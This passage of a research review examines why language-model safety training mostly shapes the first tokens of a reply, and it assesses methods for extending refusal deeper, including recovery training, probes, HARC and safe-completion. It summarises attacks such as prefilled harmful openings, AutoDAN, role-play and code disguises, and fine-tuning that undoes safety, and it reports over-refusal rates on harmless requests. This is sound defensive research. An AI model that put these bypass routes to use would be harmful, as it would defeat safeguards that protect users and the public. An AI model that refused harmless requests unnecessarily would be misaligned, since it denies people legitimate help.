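| 5 | 90% | 94% |

With a strong penalty (λ = 5), the ideal model diverges from the base model more at the second token (1.96) than at the first (0.38), given text that begins by complying. Qi and colleagues measured the opposite pattern in real models. The standard objective therefore does favour a change at a later token when that token can still avert harm, so something else must explain why real models don't make this change.

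The most likely explanation is that as the model learns to refuse at the first token, it writes fewer replies in which the second token matters. Once it complies only 2% of the time, the gradient at the second token has fallen from 0.045 to 0.0018, and training may stop long before the model learns to avert harm there. Qi and colleagues gave essentially this explanation for reinforcement learning. For training on example replies, they pointed out that people don't naturally write refusals that begin with harmful text. Young acknowledges that the theory describes where optimization ends up, not how it gets there.

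### Continuing what has begun

Young's gradient formula covers training in which the model writes its own replies and a judge scores them, but much safety training uses existing replies. Supervised fine-tuning makes every token of an example refusal more likely, and DPO also makes every token of a rejected reply less likely. In theory, DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning, but its gradient includes a term for each token whether or not that token affects harm. The zero-gradient result therefore doesn't explain why these methods act mostly on the first tokens.

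*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives an explanation that does apply to them. It defines autoregressive consistency as a model's tendency to continue the kind of response it has begun. In the strict form, for any small ε, there is a position after which the base model gives each next token of the training reply a probability above 1 − ε.

A model learns little from a token it already expects. If it gives the correct token probability p, the gradient on that token's score before conversion to a probability has size 1 − p. This is 0.95 for an opening "I" with probability 0.05, but only 0.01 for a later word with probability 0.99 in a stock refusal. Fine-tuning on complete refusals would therefore mostly change the opening, even though every token counts equally in the loss.

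Lyu and colleagues prove that the effect persists over many training steps. Each update changes the probabilities of late tokens only slightly, so the model remains nearly as confident about them and the next update is small too. The proof requires a learning rate that shrinks as the number of steps grows, which limits how much training it covers.

They then measured the probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, as expected, but levelled off at around 0.5. With ε = 0.5, their bound on the late gradients is as large as the bounded quantity can get anyway, so the theorem no longer implies anything. They describe the result as a soft version of the assumption, and argue that 0.5 is high when the same thing can be said in many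 ways. But the gradient at a token with probability 0.5 would still be about half as large as at a very unexpected token. The average may also come from a mixture of nearly certain tokens and a few surprising ones, in which case training would still change some late tokens considerably.

The two accounts partly overlap, because confidence in the continuation also reduces the signal in reinforcement learning. If the model in the two-token example continued a harmful answer with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, the harm information of the second token would fall from 0.045 to about 0.005. The accounts differ for late tokens that are hard to predict but harmless, such as the name of one of several support services a refusal could recommend. Fine-tuning on examples should change the probabilities of those tokens, whereas training that only penalizes harm should change them only through side effects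 of shared weights.

Lyu and colleagues also found that inserting harmful text partway through a refusal often made the rest of the reply harmful. Even a long refusal therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest of the reply will be harmless if someone inserts text the model would almost never have written itself.

### Do early tokens simply get larger gradients?

Bach and colleagues (AAAI 2026) attribute shallow alignment to left-to-right training. They argue that the training signal reaches early tokens through shorter chains of computation, and that early positions also receive gradients from the losses at all later positions. They call this gradient concentration.

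Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size at each position, but their main evidence comes from comparing finished models. Besides the divergence, they count "base-favoured" tokens, which are more likely under the base model than under the aligned one. There were about 45 of these per position at the start of replies to harmful prompts and 35 later, compared with 30 and 25 for benign prompts. Most were punctuation, formatting or common words. They interpret these tokens as a sign of incomplete safety training, but any two models that differ must have such tokens, because each model's probabilities add up to 1. For this count, they compared the Llama-3.1 base model with the Llama-3 chat model, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with safety training.

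The argument also applies to all other left-to-right training, including pretraining, which does teach models to predict tokens deep into a text. It therefore doesn't by itself explain why safety training in particular should fail on later tokens. Autoregressive consistency provides a reason, because the base model can already continue a refusal but doesn't readily start one.

Qi and colleagues measured gradients by position while undoing safety training, by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers. The loss and the gradients were much larger at the first few tokens, and so was the resulting change in the model. This fits the rule that models learn most from tokens they don't expect, because a safety-trained model gives the opening of a harmful answer a very low probability. It doesn't show that the gradients had the same pattern during the original safety training.

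### Models that don't write from left to right

In an ordinary language model, the first tokens of the reply are also the first ones the model chooses. In a diffusion language model they may not be, because at each step the model predicts a token for every blank position but keeps only some of the predictions, which can be at any position in the reply.

*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) used this to test whether position or timing matters more in two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. In the chat versions, refusal words such as "sorry" typically appeared within the first 8% of steps and the first 8% of positions, so timing and position normally coincide. To separate them, the researchers fixed a refusal phrase at different places in the base models' blank replies before the first step. The table shows the share of harmful replies.

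| Position of the refusal phrase | LLaDA base | Dream base |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 86% | 66% |
| 1% of the way through | 8% | 11% |
| 12.5% | 17% | 25% |
| 25% | 35% | 36% |
| 50% | 35% | 49% |
| 75% | 42% | 60% |

A refusal phrase three quarters of the way through the reply still halved the harmful replies from LLaDA, although it hardly affected Dream. The phrase worked best at the start. A phrase of agreement made the chat versions give more harmful replies, and it also had the most effect at the start. Wang and colleagues call the influence of early steps "shallow-step alignment". The judge might rate a reply as safer just because it contains a refusal phrase, which could account for some of the improvement.

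*DiffuGuard* likewise found that the safety of tokens fixed in early steps strongly influences the final output. *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, by Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues, found that the way a model generates text affected its safety separately from its learned representations. These results fit Young's account well, because its derivation works for any order in which a model fixes its tokens. If the tokens fixed first have the most influence on the outcome, they should carry the most harm information wherever they are in the response. An explanation based only on left-to-right training fits these results less well.

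Xie, Song and Luo (2026), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, found instead that inserting a phrase in the middle of LLaDA's replies made them more harmful than inserting one at the start, where the model often agreed at first and then refused. However, they used phrases of agreement at the start and phrases that introduce a further step in the middle, so the wording changed along with the position. Wang and colleagues used the same phrase at every position, so their comparison is cleaner. Xie and colleagues also found that, for both harmful and harmless requests, LLaDA fills in its replies largely from left to right even though it doesn't have to. This may be why refusals in diffusion models still appear mostly at the start.

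Researchers can also watch a refusal form and disappear in a diffusion model, because the model's prediction for a blank can change until the model fixes it. Wang and colleagues tracked the first 16 positions of replies from the chat versions. In LLaDA, a word associated with refusals was the top prediction for at least one blank at some point in 98% of the replies that turned out harmful and in all the safe ones. The model fixed such a word in 4% of the harmful replies and 98% of the safe ones. The signal lasted an average of 7 steps in harmful replies and 21 in safe ones. Dream showed the same pattern.

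The 98% figure probably overstates how often the models came close to refusing. It includes every case where a refusal word was the top prediction even once in 16 positions, and the list of refusal words for Dream includes "really" and "information", which are common in other replies. The difference in how long the signal lasted is more informative, and suggests that in these models, as in the reasoning models with a refusal cliff, a tendency to refuse can be detectable for a while without determining the reply.

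## Can safety training reach the rest of the response?

Further training can make a model stop a harmful answer well after it has begun, often with little loss of general ability. Other methods stop the answer by using information about harm that the model already encodes. No published test appears to show that any of these methods makes a model predict harm earlier. Most of the results are consistent with a model that detects harm once it is in the text, or one that has just learned to refuse at more points in the response.

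### Forecasting, noticing or repeating

Suppose a model starts explaining how to open a locked filing cabinet, then stops and refuses. It may have predicted that the answer would help a thief, or detected that what it has written already does. Or it may have learned to write "I can't help with that" after this kind of request, regardless of how much of the reply it has written.

A researcher could test this by giving the model different openings for the same reply and counting how often it refuses to continue. The researcher could also sample continuations from the model as it was before the new training to see where each opening usually leads.

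| Opening supplied | Model forecasts harm | Model notices harm | Model repeats refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless so far, usually leads to calling a locksmith | Rarely refuses | Rarely refuses | Often refuses |
| Harmless so far, usually leads to bypassing the lock | Often refuses | Rarely refuses | Often refuses |
| Already explains how to bypass the lock | Often refuses | Often refuses | Often refuses |

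The test would need many openings of each kind, because a model could also learn to refuse after particular phrases. No published study appears to include this test for any of the methods for extending safety training.

### Training on interrupted answers

Ordinary safety training rarely shows a model how to recover from a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues wrote examples that do, each consisting of a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer and then a refusal. In one, the reply to a request for bomb-making instructions begins "Step 1: Gather phosphorus I cannot fulfill your request."

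They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples. Half the time, the refusal came straight after the request, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers, so that it would keep answering those as before.

Retraining cut the share of harmful replies from 42.1% to 2.8% when the model was given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when it was given the first 40. It helped less against an attack that adds an optimised string of text to the request, where the share fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. General quality dropped slightly. The original Llama won 51.8% of comparisons with an older model, and the retrained one won 49.5%.

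These openings were all shorter than the longest ones in training. Zhang and colleagues later tried longer ones on a version of Gemma-2-9B trained by the same method. It refused about 90% of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text, but only 47–61% of the time after 500, depending on the set of requests. The ordinary Gemma model refused at most 1.3% of the time after 500 tokens, so the training still had a large effect. But 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the trained model's refusal rate at 100 tokens from 90% to 10%.

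It is unclear how much this training increases unnecessary refusals. Zhang and colleagues describe the increase as substantial, and they found one in Llama-2. But on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Gemma refused 12.8% of requests with the training and 14.0% without it.

The method may mostly teach models to repeat refusals. In the training data, a harmful request always leads to a refusal, either at once or after 80 tokens, so a model can learn when to refuse from the request alone. Results from AutoDAN, an attack that searches for wordings that get harmful requests answered, fit this explanation. It succeeded 94% of the time against the retrained Gemma and 92% against the original. A model that had learned to recognise harm in its own answers should have stopped more often, because the attack changes only the wording of the request.

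Qi and colleagues also tried protecting the opening of the response instead of extending the training. During later fine-tuning, they penalised changes to the model's probabilities for the first five tokens much more heavily than changes for later tokens. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful answers, Llama gave harmful replies 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without the protection. This could help a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, but it doesn't defend against an attacker who supplies the opening.

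### A penalty for failing to turn back

In Young's theory, training that only penalises harm gives a model no reason to turn back after the harm horizon. Young therefore proposes adding a separate penalty to the training objective:

μ × E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ × (1 − P(yₜ ∈ R)) ]

R is a set of tokens that might begin a refusal, such as "I" or "Sorry", and E is the average over harmful openings the developer chose. The penalty is high when the model is unlikely to write a token from R. μ sets the penalty's strength, and γ, which is at most 1, sets how quickly it fades at later positions.

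After the harm horizon, Young can calculate exactly how an ideal model would balance this penalty against staying close to the base model. If the base model writes a recovery token with probability p₀, the ideal model does so with probability p, where

p / (1 − p) = e^β × p₀ / (1 − p₀), with β = μγᵗ⁻¹

The penalty adds β to the log-odds. If p₀ is 0.01 and β is 3, the new odds are e³ × 0.01 / 0.99, or about 0.203. That is a probability of 0.203 / 1.203, or about 0.17.

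The probability of 0.17 is for a single position, and a model can turn back at many positions. If the probability stayed at 0.17 for ten tokens and each draw were independent, the model would write at least one recovery token 84% of the time, compared with about 10% for the base model. But the effect can fade quickly. With γ = 0.99, a shift of 3 at the first token shrinks to 1.1 by token 101, where it would raise a probability of 0.01 only to about 0.03.

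The penalty also does little where the base model almost never turns back. If p₀ is one in a million, raising the probability to one half takes a shift of 13.8. Under the formula, a shift of 3 raises a probability of 0.01 by 0.16 and a probability of 0.5 by 0.45, which contradicts Young's remark that 0.01 gains more in absolute terms.

Young did not test the penalty on a model. As written, it rewards only the first word of a refusal, and a word like "I" can also begin a sentence that isn't a refusal, such as "I recommend a thin screwdriver". It also doesn't require the model to judge what the supplied text says or where it is heading. Of all the methods, it comes closest to only rewarding refusal phrases at more positions. Young suggests measuring the probability of recovery at many positions, which would show whether the penalty works far into a response. Supplying harmless openings as well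 would show whether the model had learned to distinguish them from harmful ones.

### Putting the easy examples first

Training can also make a model less likely to continue harmful text when the training data contains no examples of recovery. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* uses ordinary DPO pairs of safe and unsafe replies but changes their order. The researchers had the model answer each request before training, then counted a pair as easy if the model's answer was closer in meaning to the safe reply and hard if it was closer to the unsafe one.

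They then trained in three stages, from easy pairs to hard ones, and gradually added harder pairs within each stage. DPO normally limits how far a model can move from a fixed reference model. Here, the model produced by each stage became the reference for the next.

To measure the effect at each position, they compared the probability of the next token of an unsafe reply before and after training:

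δₜ = log P_before(yₜ) − log P_after(yₜ)

δ averaged 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version across positions 20–100 and three models. With natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with standard DPO and about 8,100 times less likely with the staged version.

The models were also less likely to continue a harmful answer that had been started for them. After 20 tokens of such an answer, the share of harmful replies fell from 42% with standard DPO to 29% in Llama-3-8B, from 60% to 24% in Qwen3-8B and from 34% to 15% in Yi-1.5-9B. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test fell by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points, and the models refused at most 1.1% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

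The rise from 3.3 to 9.0 may overstate how much the training targets harm, because updating the reference lets the model move further from where it started, which could make many kinds of text less likely. Taking the same measurement on good answers to harmless requests would show how much of the change is specific to unsafe text. But updating the reference can't explain all of the improvement in behaviour. An earlier method also updates it but shuffles the examples within each stage, and Qwen3-8B trained that way still gave harmful replies 43% of the time after a supplied opening.

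Making one harmful continuation less likely doesn't guarantee a refusal, because the model may write another harmful continuation instead. The results don't show whether staged training teaches a model to notice harm or to avoid typical unsafe wording after certain requests. Measuring δ on harmless replies to harmful requests could help distinguish these two possibilities. If the model suppressed those replies as strongly as harmful ones, it would be responding to the request and not to the content of the reply.

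### Asking the model again partway through

Any-Depth Alignment, the method that Zhang and colleagues built on their probe results, doesn't change the model's weights. At regular intervals, a program pauses the response and inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. In one version, the model then writes up to 20 more tokens, and the program ends the response if they contain a refusal. If they don't, the program discards them and the original response continues. In the other version, the program ends the response if a linear probe detects harm in the hidden state at the marker.

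After 500 tokens of harmful text, Gemma-2-9B refused 79–94% of the time with the first version, and the probe stopped at least 99.7% of responses. The first version also works on models whose hidden states outsiders can't read. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate from below 25% to over 95%. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning on Gemma, the probe still stopped more than 99% of responses that followed 100 tokens of harmful text.

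The probe takes about 25 milliseconds per check. On XSTest, it wrongly stopped 0.4% of responses to harmless requests. This isn't directly comparable with Gemma's own refusal rate of 14.0%, because the probe's figure appears to count only responses that it flagged. The probe can't undo a refusal the model has already written, and some harmful text may reach the user before the next check.

This method seems to detect harm late. In Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden states for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped when Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker before the response began, and separated more clearly as the response went on. If the hidden states forecast harm, they should have separated earlier. But Zhang and colleagues compared them in a two-dimensional projection, which can hide differences present in the full hidden state. A better test would be to run the probe on openings that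 are still harmless but lead to different outcomes, which wouldn't require retraining the model.

In a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe still decoded information about harm almost perfectly, but the model often didn't use that information to refuse when given the chance.

### Linking the harm signal to refusal

*HARC* tries to make the model itself act on this information. It first examines how attacks affect the harmfulness and refusal directions while a model processes the prompt. Asking the model to play an unrestricted character weakened the refusal signal but not the harm signal. Rewriting the request to sound innocent weakened the harm signal, and disguising it as a programming task weakened both. With the first two attacks, both signals became strong again once the model was writing the harmful answer, but the model kept writing.

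The training therefore strengthens both signals on harmful requests. For each signal, the researchers measured the cosine a between the model's hidden state and the corresponding direction, and added a loss when it fell below a margin m:

L = max(0, m − a_harm) + max(0, m − a_refusal)

If m is 0.3, a harm signal of 0.4 and a refusal signal of 0.1 give a loss of 0.2, all from the weak refusal signal. For harmless requests, any positive signal adds to the loss. The researchers applied this loss both at the end of the prompt and to the average hidden state over the first 32 tokens of the response. They also trained the model to write refusals and to keep its answers to harmless requests close to its original answers.

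| Model | Training | Attacks that succeeded | XSTest requests refused | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 43.0% | 10.9% | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 0.647 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 0.670 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None added | 63.2% | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 0.630 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 0.717 |

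Both methods used the same data, but only HARC explicitly kept answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. That constraint could account for much of its advantage on XSTest and on ability. HARC helped little where the harm signal was weak to begin with. Harmful requests disguised as programming tasks still succeeded 29% of the time on Llama, down from 35%. Anyone with access to the weights could undo the training with about 160 harmful examples.

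The loss adds the two signals separately, so it can be low without one signal causing the other. A researcher could test for a causal link by strengthening only the harm signal in the trained model and checking whether the refusal signal also gets stronger and the model refuses more often.

HARC could help a model detect harm in the first 32 tokens of its response, but the main tests all used attacks that change the request. They don't show whether the model would stop a harmful answer that is already hundreds of tokens long. Tests that supply harmful openings of different lengths would show this.

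### Rewarding the finished answer

OpenAI used safe-completion training for its GPT-5 models. The model first learns from examples to choose among a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response according to its helpfulness multiplied by its safety.

Suppose the reward model scores replies to the filing cabinet request by multiplying helpfulness by safety. An explanation of how to bypass the lock might get 1 × 0 = 0. A curt refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and advice on proving ownership to a locksmith might get 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Training that only checks whether the model refused would reward the last two equally if it counted both as refusals.

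Yuan and colleagues compared this with refusal training, using two versions of a model similar to o4-mini. The two versions differed only in safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, though those models differ in many other ways. Outside reviewers judged responses to 2,000 requests related to illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Safe, refusal training | Safe, safe-completion | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe-completion |
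|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched models | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

In a larger automated comparison, the matched safe-completion model was safer on requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly less severe. On requests about dangerous biology, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

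The automated helpfulness scores are somewhat biased toward the new method. A bare refusal received the lowest possible score, so a model that adds alternatives to its refusals will score higher almost by definition. The scores also covered only the responses judged safe, which weren't the same set for both models. The human reviewers' preference is better evidence that the responses improved.

This reward encourages a model to forecast its answer more directly than the other methods do, although the model could also earn it by sorting requests more finely. The policy still depends partly on the request. For example, if a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that it could give someone else.

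A researcher could test this with the matched models by having both continue answers that are still harmless but usually lead to a dangerous detail. If the safe-completion model changed course before the detail more often than the other model, while continuing other openings normally, that would suggest it had learned to forecast harm. If it left out the detail only when it chose a general answer from the start, sorting requests more finely would be enough to explain the results. Both are reasoning models and could plan their answers in the reasoning trace, so the researcher would also have to hold the trace fixed or switch it off.

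*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more limited approach. It aims not to change which requests a model refuses, and steers the refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### What three training methods traded off

Nguyen and colleagues proposed three conditions for robust safety training. Refusal shouldn't depend on a few components of the model, steering towards safety shouldn't damage other abilities, and developers should be able to correct refusals with small, local changes. None of the three training methods they compared met all these conditions in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B or Qwen3-8B.

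The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests in plain and disguised forms, followed by the share of harmless XSTest requests refused.

| Training | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Example replies | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| Examples with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
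| Preferences between replies | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Preference training gave the strongest protection but made all three models refuse about a third of the harmless requests. In Gemma, it also spread refusal fairly evenly across components, and after that, steering a single attention head did not correct the unnecessary refusals. Training with reasoning almost eliminated unnecessary refusals in Gemma, but the reasoning adds computation to every response, and 38.6% of attacks from a harder set still succeeded. Steering damaged Llama's other abilities regardless of the training method. After preference training, the strongest steering lowered Llama's score on a small set of MMLU questions from 28.5% to zero.

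Some of this trade-off follows almost directly from the conditions. If many components each contribute a little to refusal, changing one of them will usually have little effect. Larger edits might still correct such a model without damaging it, so the results don't show that the conditions are incompatible in general. The comparison with preference training is less controlled than the other two because preference training needs pairs of replies, which required a different dataset.

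The number of components a model uses to refuse is separate from how far into a response it can refuse. A model could use one attention head to refuse at every position, or use hundreds of components to write only the first "I'm sorry". Repeating the component analysis at several points in a harmful answer, on a model trained with recovery examples, would show whether late refusals use the same components as early ones.
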